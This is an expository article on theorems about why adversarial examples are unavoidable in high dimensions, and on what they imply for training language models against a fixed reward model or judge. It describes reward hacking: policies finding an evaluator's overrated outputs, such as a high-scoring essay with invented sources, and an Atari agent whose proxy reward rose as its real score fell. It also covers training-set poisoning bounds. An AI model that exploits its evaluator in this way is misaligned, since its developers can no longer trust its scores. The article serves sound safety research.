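# Inevitability theorems for adversarial examples and what they imply for a fixed evaluator

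## What is an adversarial example, and what is a fixed evaluator?

An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered version of an ordinary one, that a machine-learning model gets wrong. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. They changed each pixel value by at most .007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, raising or lowering it so as to increase the network's error. People see no difference between the two pictures. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports, labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

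In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a similar search to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

Researchers have since proved theorems that make such failures look unavoidable. The theorems concern high-dimensional inputs, which consist of many numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Under certain assumptions, almost every such input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong or labels differently.

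Those results are about classifiers, but they bear on a worry about how developers train AI systems. Developers train a language model partly by scoring its outputs with a second model and making the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. One could argue from the theorems that the scoring model has errors near every possible output, and that training, because it searches for high scores, will eventually find those errors and produce a model whose outputs score well but are bad.

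*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, contains a short version of this argument. It warns that learned reward functions may be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples and describes an AI system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as an error or a nearby input, and on what kind of search the training process performs.

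### Inputs, distances and errors

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label h(x). For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a collection of small grey images, x is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the dimension n is 784. The data distribution gives the probability of each possible input. Almost all of the probability falls on images that look like digits and almost none on random static, although static makes up nearly all of the 784-dimensional space.

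The ground truth, c, gives the correct label c(x), which in practice is whatever a careful person would answer. The theory usually assumes that every input has exactly one correct label, which is a weaker assumption for a clear picture of a 7 than for an essay. The classifier's risk is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) when x is drawn from the data distribution. Its error region is the set of all inputs on which the two differ. That set includes inputs that never come up in ordinary use, so a classifier with a tiny risk can still have an error region that covers a large part of the input space.

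Saying that an input is near an error requires a measure of distance, and the literature on adversarial examples uses several. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy limited to .007 for the panda. The Hamming distance is the number of coordinates that differ, which suits inputs made of bits or words.

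The choice of distance matters because two changes can be the same size under one distance and very different under another. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an l2 distance of 0.28, an l-infinity distance of 0.01 and a Hamming distance of 784. Changing only one pixel, by 0.28, gives the same l2 distance, but the l-infinity distance is 28 times larger and the Hamming distance is 1.

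None of the three is correct in general. Biggio and colleagues argue that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect how much a change hinders the person making it. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement. Someone hiding malware in a PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove any, a restriction that no plain distance expresses.

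In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) build their theorems on expanding the error region to include every point within distance r of it. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input falls in this expanded region, meaning that it is either in the error region already or within r of it. At r = 0 this is the ordinary risk, and the interesting question is how fast it rises as r grows.

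### Three definitions that usually agree

Suppose someone changes an input x into a nearby input x′. There is more than one way to say that the change has fooled the classifier. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with the classifier's new answer, h(x′):

- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the new input;
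- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the original input.

The prediction-change definition is practical because applying it doesn't require knowing the true labels. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x and counts it as adversarial if the classifier fails to recover the original label.

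The panda meets all three definitions. The definitions coincide when the classifier was right about x to begin with and the change is too small to alter the correct label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that accurate image classifiers and small changes come close to satisfying both conditions, which is why much experimental work can ignore the difference between the definitions. The difference does matter in theorems about arbitrary classifiers.

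The definitions differ most clearly for a classifier that never errs. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, where the sign of the first coordinate determines whether the true label is "north" or "south". In high dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator (a case of concentration of measure). With n = 10,000 and a radius of 1, their bound implies that at least 99% of points have a first coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. If a point moves from just north of the equator to just south of it, its true label and a perfect classifier's prediction both change from "north" to "south". Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the moved point is an adversarial example, and nearly every point has one. Under the error-region definition it is not, because "south"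 is correct. A perfect classifier has an empty error region, so no change, however large, produces an adversarial example in this sense.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, with a classifier looking robust under prediction change but fragile under the error region. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of random bits that answer "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, and a learned classifier checks those 5 and 95 irrelevant ones. The classifier almost always answers "no" and is wrong about 3% of the time. Changing its answer requires turning every 0 among its 100 bits into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average, so it looks very robust by the prediction-change measure. Making it wrong only requires setting the 5 relevant bits to 1, which takes about 2.5 flips on average, because the true answer is then "yes" and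 the classifier still answers "no".

The error-region definition is the one to use for anything that scores another model's work. Suppose a grader gives a correct proof full marks, then gives it none after someone reverses a sign in the crucial step. The grade has changed a lot because of a tiny edit, but the grader is working properly. This may still count as a vulnerability in a theorem about prediction change, but a developer should worry about bad work getting a high score.

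### Evaluators, policies and training against a score

An evaluator, as used here, is anything that scores outputs. Examples include a classifier that sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable, and a formal checker, which is a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows the rules of logic. The kinds that matter most for language models are reward models and judges. A reward model is a network trained to give an output a numerical score, typically using data on which of two outputs people prefer. A judge is a language model that grades an output by following written instructions.

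The model under training is called the policy. It can be thought of as a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt, it produces some replies often, others rarely, and most possible strings of text almost never. In each round of reinforcement learning against a score, the policy produces a batch of outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. A cruder method, which requires no training, is to draw, say, 100 outputs from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods select for whatever the evaluator rates highly.

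The evaluator's score is a proxy for an output's true value, which is how good the output is by the standard the evaluator is meant to measure. The overrated set consists of the outputs that score high although their true value is low. It is the counterpart of the error region, except that it contains only mistakes in the output's favour.

A fixed evaluator is one that does not change while something optimizes against it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes such an evaluator when it contrasts a potentially powerful agent with a reward function that is a "static object", unable to respond to attempts to game it. The alternative is to keep collecting human feedback on the policy's current output and updating the reward model during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda built around learned reward, explains that when the reward model is frozen,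 nobody can correct the loopholes the agent discovers. It reproduces an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose over time while the actual game score plummeted.

An evaluator is fixed for as long as it does not change, regardless of its quality. A proof checker that has not changed in ten years is a fixed evaluator, and may be an excellent one. A reward model that its developers retrain every month is fixed between updates.

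### Existing, being found and being selected

The argument from the theorems to training relies on claims that differ in strength. The weakest is that an error exists near a given input, meaning that the classifier is wrong on some x′ within distance r of it. The definition of adversarial risk requires only this. Diochnos and colleagues point out that such an x′ may exist but be computationally infeasible to find. Bastounis and colleagues likewise distinguish inevitability (whether a small harmful change exists for a typical input) from computability (whether anyone can find it in practice).

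Whether a search can find a nearby error is a separate question from whether one exists, and the answer depends heavily on the search. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and added random noise to the training images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise three times as strong caused errors on 5% of the images. They also ran a search that used the network's own gradients, which show how the output responds to each pixel. It found changes averaging only 0.058 per pixel that made the network wrong on every image. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the effects of random noise in different pixels tend to cancel, whereas a chosen change can make hundreds of tiny effects on the output add up.

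Even a directed search can fail. Biggio and colleagues warn that gradient descent may move into regions far from any real data, where it stalls or the attacker cannot be confident that the sample will evade the classifier. An attacker who cannot inspect the classifier has to train a substitute on similar data and hope that samples that fool the substitute will also fool the classifier.

The strongest claim is that optimizing for score leads to the evaluator's error, which requires the error to score higher than the alternatives. An attacker in the classical setting starts from a particular input, can change it only slightly, and wants any mistake. A policy in training has no such starting input or distance limit, and the training algorithm reinforces mistakes only when they raise the score. Suppose a reward model gives a 9 to an honest essay that deserves a 9, and a 7 to an essay with invented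 sources that deserves a 2. An attacker looking for errors would have succeeded with the second essay, but a process that selects the highest score would choose the first. If the second essay scored 9.5 instead, the same process would choose it every time it turned up.

An adversarial example also has to arise in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that an agent, unlike most attackers in the literature, cannot necessarily give the reward model any input it chooses and must produce that input through its own actions. Training can also fall short of the best-scoring behaviour because the agent explores too little or training stalls early. These obstacles protect against errors that are rare or hard to reach, but much less against errors the policy already produces occasionally, since ordinary training will reinforce those even without an attacker's intent. *AI Safety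 in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly notes that when models exploit the helper models meant to supervise them, the "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps.

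## Why are errors close to almost every input in high dimensions?

The weakest of these claims is that an error exists near almost every input. It follows largely from the geometry of high-dimensional space, and the proofs need no assumption about how the classifier works. They are easiest to follow on a sphere, where the calculation takes a few lines. Researchers have also trained networks in this setting to see how closely the theory describes them.

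### Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator

A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. The coordinates are interchangeable, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 when n = 500. Whichever direction we call north, the point's height above or below the equator behaves like a single coordinate, so it too is usually around 0.045, on a sphere whose poles are at heights 1 and −1.

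On an ordinary globe of radius 1, exactly 10% of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 of the equator. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, about 97% of the surface does, and more than 99.999% lies within 0.2. *Concentration of Measure Phenomena for Quantum States on a Higher Dimensional Equator* (2026) contains a version of the calculation. In n dimensions, the points at angle θ from the equator form a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, and the size of that slice is proportional to cos θ raised to the power n − 2. On a globe the power is 1, so the slices shrink gradually towards the pole. In 500 dimensions the power is 498, and the slice at height 0.2 is only about 1/26,000 the size of the equator.

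Suppose a set covers the northern half of this 500-dimensional sphere. Expanding it by 0.1 adds the band just south of the equator, which raises its share of the surface from 50% to nearly 99%. This is an example of concentration of measure, where almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the total. On this sphere, α(0.1) is about 1.3%.

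### Why a cap is the worst case

A classifier's errors need not form a hemisphere, so the argument uses the isoperimetric inequality, which covers sets of every shape. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the oldest version of the inequality as a fencing problem, in which a round plot of land needs less fence than any other plot of the same area. For the same reason, a thin border adds less area to a round plot than to any other plot of the same area.

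On a sphere, the counterpart of the round plot is a spherical cap, which is everything north of some line of latitude. The inequality guarantees that if a set E and a cap C cover the same share of the sphere, then expanding E by any distance r covers at least as much of the sphere as expanding C by r.

A fixed quantity of errors on a sphere is farthest from typical inputs when the errors are all packed into a cap around one pole, because scattered errors would each have their own neighbourhood of nearby inputs. On a globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, so most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that a cap with 1% of it has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, and most other points are just below its edge.

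*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses this to bound the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is right on a share p of the sphere, with p at least one half, so its error region covers 1 − p. By the isoperimetric inequality, the mean distance for an error region of this size is greatest when the region is a spherical cap. Calculating the bound therefore requires finding where such a cap begins and its mean distance from a random point.

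In high dimensions a single coordinate of a random point closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the number of standard deviations above the mean that separates the lowest share p of a normal distribution from the rest. It is 2.33 for p = 99%. The cap then begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, an estimate that a lemma in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) confirms for large n. A typical point starts near height 0 and has to climb to the edge of the cap, so

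mean distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

The formal theorem gives this distance only up to a constant factor. To check the estimate, Gilmer and colleagues sampled a million points and averaged their distances to caps. The averages closely matched the estimate.

For n = 500, √n is about 22.4. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of 1 in 10 million gives 5.20/22.4, or about 0.23. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, because they lie in almost perpendicular directions. So even for the more accurate classifier, a typical point is about six times closer to an error than to another random point.

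The bound on the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only a little more than doubles it. At the same error rate, errors are 10 times closer on a sphere with 100 times as many dimensions.

### Networks trained on two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues built a classification task on this geometry. The classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. A simple rule does this perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. The researchers instead trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

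Next they searched for mistakes by starting at a random point, moving it in small steps that increased the network's error, and putting it back on its original sphere after each step. The correct label therefore could not change, and every error they found was a point the data distribution could have produced. One popular explanation, by contrast, held that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, outside the region where real data fall. The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

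The network's mean distance of 0.18 is fairly close to 0.23, the approximate maximum for a classifier that errs once in 10 million points. Its true error rate is unknown, however, because 20 million correct answers only put an upper limit on it. A lower error rate would allow a larger mean distance.

The researchers repeated the training with fewer dimensions. Below 100, their search eventually stopped finding errors, although a failed search does not prove that there were none. At 100 dimensions the mean distance settled at about 0.7, compared with 0.18 at 500. For a fixed error rate, the bound falls by a factor of only about 2.2 from 100 to 500 dimensions. The rest of the drop must come from the networks, which either made more errors in 500 dimensions or made them closer to most inputs.

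This kind of bound is only an upper limit, so trained networks could have fallen far below it. Gilmer and colleagues tested this by training 60 models in 500 dimensions, with four runs for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes. At several points during training, they estimated each model's error rate from a million samples and its mean distance to an error from 100 searches. All the measurements were close to the theoretical limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as a much simpler one.

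This result makes it hard to blame the architecture for how close the errors are, at least on this data. The networks' errors were already about as far from typical points as errors covering that much of the sphere can be, so moving them much farther away would require a lower error rate. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to estimate from a million samples.

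### How a network can be almost perfect and still have errors

One of the three architectures, which Gilmer and colleagues call the quadratic network, is simple enough to analyse exactly. After a rotation of the input, it squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with 1. It separates the two spheres perfectly if every coefficient lies between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. If even one coefficient falls outside that range, the network misclassifies some points on one of the spheres.

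Training on 50 million points put all 500 coefficients in the right range, and the network had no adversarial examples. A network trained on only a million points also made no mistakes on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was no higher than 1 in 100 billion, but most of its coefficients were wrong. (The paper gives the number of wrong coefficients as 325 in one place and 394 in another.)

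A network with so many wrong coefficients can be this accurate because the errors in them cancel. On a typical point, all the squared coordinates are small and of similar size, so the total depends mainly on the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. The network misclassifies only points with unusually large coordinates in a few badly weighted directions, and such points are extremely rare. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a model of this type could ignore 62% of the coordinates and misclassify only about one point in 100 trillion.

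Ordinary training does not reliably remove errors this rare, because they barely affect the average loss. When the quadratic network started training with every coefficient correct, its average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples had come back after 1,000 steps.

Another experiment on concentric spheres found errors close to the training data. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) describes how Nagarajan and Kolter moved each of a network's training points straight across to the other sphere, changing each point's correct label. The network misclassified every moved point, even though the moved set has the same distribution as fresh data, on which such networks are usually very accurate.

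### From the sphere to any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a general version of this argument that uses only the concentration function α, without the exact worst-case shape that the isoperimetric inequality identifies. If the classifier's ordinary risk is ε and b₁ is a distance large enough that α(b₁) < ε, then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. The share within b₁ + b₂ of an error is at least 1 − α(b₂).

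The proof has two steps. The first shows that more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of the error region E, which has probability ε. Suppose instead that at most half do, and let S be the set of all the other inputs, which then has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of the concentration function, expanding S by b₁ gives a set with probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε. The probabilities of E and the expanded S therefore add up to more than 1, so the two sets overlap and some error lies within b₁ of a point in S. This is a contradiction, because every point in S is farther than b₁ from every error.

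The inputs within b₁ of an error now hold more than half of the probability. By the definition of the concentration function again, at most a share α(b₂) of the probability lies farther than b₂ from this set. The remaining inputs, which are almost all of them when α(b₂) is small, are within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

On the 500-dimensional sphere with an error rate of 1%, each step takes a distance of about 0.104. So 99% of the sphere lies within about 0.21 of an error for any classifier with that error rate.

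Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds have worse constants than those derived from an exact isoperimetric inequality. But their theorem applies wherever an upper bound on the concentration function is known, and there are several ways to prove such bounds without knowing the worst-case shape.

The proof also works when E is not a set of mistakes. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the error region can be replaced with any undesired event that depends on the input, the classifier and the truth, as long as its probability exceeds α(b₁). E could be the set of inputs that crash a program, or an evaluator's overrated set. If 1% of the outputs drawn from a sufficiently concentrated distribution are overrated, almost every output has an overrated one nearby.

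The same result applies to desirable events. A classifier that is right only 1% of the time on such a distribution has a correctly classified point close to almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues note that, in their setting, a small change will usually turn a misclassified point into a correctly classified one, so typical errors are all "adversarial" relative to some ordinary point. They conclude that a defender cannot hope to find a property that distinguishes adversarial examples from other errors.

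### Lévy families and independent coordinates

How close the errors are depends on how quickly α(b) falls as b grows. In a normal Lévy family, it falls very quickly. This is a sequence of distributions, one for each dimension n, that satisfies

α(b) ≤ k₁ · e^(−k₂b²n)

for constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. The definition uses a scale on which typical distances between inputs stay roughly constant as n grows. The name honours Paul Lévy, who first noticed that the isoperimetric inequality gives spheres this property.

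Putting this bound into the two-step theorem shows that a share of at least 1 − γ of all inputs has an error within a distance of about

(√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n).

For a fixed error rate ε, this shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it did on the sphere. Reducing the error rate helps little because ε appears only inside a logarithm and a square root.

Many familiar distributions belong to Lévy families. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, the solid cube and a class of positively curved spaces as textbook cases. Mahloujifar and colleagues add random permutations and random rotations, and remark that "natural" probability spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. However, the distributions they list all have short mathematical descriptions, and none is a distribution of photographs or essays.

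The most flexible case is an input made of n independent coordinates, each of which can have its own distribution of any kind. The distance here is the Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound due to Michel Talagrand. If a set of inputs has probability ε, the share of inputs more than b changes away from it is at most e^(−b²/n)/ε.

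With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, this bound puts 99% of inputs within 303 changes of an error. A related bound puts the average number of changes needed at no more than 152, or about 1.5% of the input. With a million coordinates, this second bound rises to 1,517, but that is only about 0.15% of the input. The bounds on the number of changes grow like √n, so as fractions of the input they shrink like 1/√n.

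Coin tosses show where the square root comes from. If you toss 10,000 fair coins, the number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000, because the standard deviation is √10,000/2 = 50. About 1% of the time there are 5,116 heads or more. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly those sequences. Turning about 116 tails into heads is then enough to get from a typical sequence to an error. That is only about 1% of the coins, because independent variations largely cancel.

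Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same bound to training sets, treating each training example as one independent coordinate. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm, given 10,000 random examples, has a 1% chance of producing a bad model, by any definition of "bad". Someone who can see the whole training set could raise that chance to at least 99% by replacing at most 303 examples, and every replacement could have a correct label. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist, but not how to find them efficiently.

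### Noisy copies of a single photograph

These theorems require a known distribution of inputs, and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. Ford and colleagues instead used a distribution they could write down, that of a single photograph with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. They assumed that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged.

For Gaussian noise, the sets that grow least when expanded are half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary). Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, with μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that, for any classifier and any photograph, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

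Ford and colleagues give an example with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures that each consist of 3,072 numbers. If σ is 0.1, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, the formula implies that there are errors at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original. These errors are more than 20 times closer to it than a typical noisy copy is.

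The inequality applies to the noisy copies, however, and the clean photograph is not a typical noisy copy. It sits at the centre of the cloud, and errors could surround it at a distance. The formula gives the exact distance from the clean photograph only when the error region is a half-space, as it is for a linear classifier. Whether neural networks come close to this is an empirical question.

Ford and colleagues tested a photograph of a panda on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they added noise with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If that error region were a half-space, it would begin 0.246 from the clean photograph. A search found a "miniature poodle" error closer, at 0.189. The noisy copies were more than 100 times farther from the clean photograph than that error.

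The half-space estimate was therefore about right for that particular mistake. But when the search accepted any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of only 0.024, where the network labeled the image an indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based on how often one mistake occurs in noise can badly overstate the distance to the nearest mistake of any kind.

Ford and colleagues also measured the distances from noisy copies to errors for five models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found them close to the isoperimetric limit. One of the models had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and it was more robust mainly because it made fewer errors in noise. An adversarially trained model for MNIST digits was an exception. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary model, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%,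 compared with 96.9% for the ordinary model. This is consistent with the inequality, which sets only an upper limit on the distance, because an ordinary model can fall well short of that limit.

Errors on noisy inputs are also difficult to remove by training. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy versions of its training pictures, but only 77.5% on noisy versions of new ones.

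### What the proofs require

These proofs work by expanding the set of errors, so they do not apply to a classifier that makes none, such as the perfect rule for the concentric spheres. Theorems about error-free classifiers exist, but they use other definitions. A classifier that makes some errors can also keep them at least a fixed distance from most inputs as n grows, but in a normal Lévy family its error rate must then shrink exponentially with n.

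That standard is demanding, but Garg, Sharan and colleagues proved in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) that a learning method can meet it on the concentric spheres. Their method uses the distances between points. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on an outer sphere of radius 1.3. Linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A new point's links then show which sphere it is on, and moving the point by up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres does not change the answer. The method fails only on an exponentially small share of points and needs only a modest amount of training data. Standard networks did much worse on the same task, so the dimension does not make their weakness there unavoidable.

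The proofs also require the distribution to be concentrated, which high dimension does not guarantee. The two concentric spheres taken together are a counterexample. The inner sphere holds half of the probability, yet expanding it by 0.2 reaches no point of the outer sphere. If a classifier made all its mistakes on the inner sphere, every point on the outer sphere would be at least 0.3 from an error. The bound from Gilmer and colleagues applies to each sphere separately, and only if the classifier makes errors on that sphere.

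Real data may be divided in the same way, with gaps between categories that no small change can cross. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) judges that the geometry of the sphere probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions. This fits the measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found image classes confined to very small parts of the space of possible images.

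## Can a classifier without errors still be fooled?

A second family of theorems applies even to classifiers that make no errors. The proofs expand the region where the classifier gives some other answer, rather than the region where it makes errors. Any classifier that gives more than one answer, even a perfect one, has a boundary between its answers, and a small change can move a nearby input across it.

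*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows how a boundary between labels exposes a classifier to attack when inputs lie on a line. If the more likely label changes partway through an interval, a classifier can either give the same label throughout, which makes it less accurate on part of the interval, or use both labels, which leaves inputs near the switch open to attack. The length of this exposed stretch is proportional to the distance the attacker can move an input. In the worst case, the trade-off remains even when the data distribution is known exactly. The exposed stretch on a line is short if the attacker can only move inputs a small distance, but in high dimensions the exposed region can contain almost all inputs.

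### Almost every point on a sphere is near another label

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved this for data on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose the classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere. At most one label can cover more than half, so the condition holds for all the others. Let V be the peak density of class c relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A class that covers the whole sphere evenly has V = 1, and one that evenly covers a tenth of it has V = 10. If x is a random point of class c, then with probability at least

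1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

the classifier either gets x wrong or gives a different label to some point within ε of x. The distance runs along the surface. Since the straight-line distance is never longer, the result holds for l2 distance too.

In the proof, the part of the sphere where the classifier assigns labels other than c covers at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, expanding that part by ε covers at least as much as expanding a hemisphere by ε, which covers all but a share √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. A point of class c is safe only if it lies outside the expanded part, where the classifier assigns c and every other label is more than ε away. This safe region is therefore tiny, and the probability that a point of class c falls in it is at most V times the region's share of the sphere.

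This argument does not depend on the classifier's error rate. With n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 0.1, the safe region covers at most 1.3 parts in 10 million of the sphere. If each of ten classes is spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere, at most about one point in a million is safe.

Whether the bound guarantees anything now depends on V, which can be enormous even for a class that looks large. For example, suppose a class evenly covers the cap north of height 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, this cap makes up only about one part in 70 million of the sphere, so V is about 70 million and the bound falls below zero, which guarantees nothing. The class is in fact safe, because a classifier that answers c on the whole northern hemisphere keeps every point of the class at least 0.1 from the boundary.

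More generally, if V grows like e^(an), where n is the number of dimensions and a is a constant, the bound is vacuous until ε reaches about √(2a), whatever n is. V grows at least this fast when the distribution is localized, meaning it puts most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n.

### The same result for pixel values between 0 and 1

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, not a sphere. For the cube and the l2 distance, the guarantee is

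1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the peak density of the class, equal to 1 if the class covers the whole cube evenly. Shafahi and colleagues proved it by turning Gaussian noise into evenly spread pixel values, one coordinate at a time, with a function that shrinks all distances by a factor of at least √(2π). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then carries over to the cube.

Their theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent where it should have π. The appendix quotes a formula for the tail of the normal distribution with e^(−t²) instead of e^(−t²/2), which doubles the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues went back to the proof and corrected the theorem. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the correct bound allows up to 0.7% of the class to be safe, while the printed bound allows only 0.03%.

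The dimension n no longer appears in the formula. It matters only because it determines the size of the cube, whose diagonal is √n, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. A change of length 2 is small compared with that diagonal, and for U = 1 it would be enough for all but about 3 points in 10 million.

But this result depends on U as much as the sphere result depended on V. Suppose each of the 3,072 values varies over only half of its range within a class. The class then fills 2^(−3,072) of the cube, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. Two images of random static are typically only 23 apart, so the theorem would cover only changes large enough to replace the whole picture.

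If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, the maximum density U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then looking for adversarial examples of the noisy images. This makes U finite, but with noise of up to 0.03 in either direction it can still be as high as (1/0.06)^n.

The result is weakest for the l-infinity distance, the one most common in experiments. The formula is the same, but ε now limits the change to each pixel, so only values well below 1 are interesting. At ε = 0.03 the formula guarantees nothing, even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not strengthen the result much, because some sets in the cube grow almost as slowly as the bound allows. One such set is the half of the cube where a particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. If a classifier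 checks only whether an image is in that half, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 can flip its answer on just 6% of the cube.

Changing a few pixels by any amount is more effective. For the Hamming distance, Shafahi and colleagues bound the safe share of the class by 2U · e^(−ε²/n). If U = 1, changing ε = 150 of the n = 3,072 values is enough to fool the classifier on more than 99.8% of points in the class.

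### Images from a smooth generator

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a generator makes the images, instead of using a density on the cube, which is an awkward way to describe photographs. The generator turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers, the latent vector, into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. Their key assumption is that the generator is smooth, so that similar latent vectors give similar pictures. In the simplest version, it has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the latent vector a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt.

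The argument takes place among the latent vectors. Any classifier of pictures also divides the latent vectors into classes. If no class has more than half of the probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts most latent vectors close to one whose picture gets a different label. Smoothness then makes the two pictures close as well. For any classifier, the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

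1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this is 83%, and at 3L it is nearly 99%. If we scale the pictures so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, it is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then about 20% of a picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. This percentage depends on the dimension of the latent vector, d, and not on the number of pixels.

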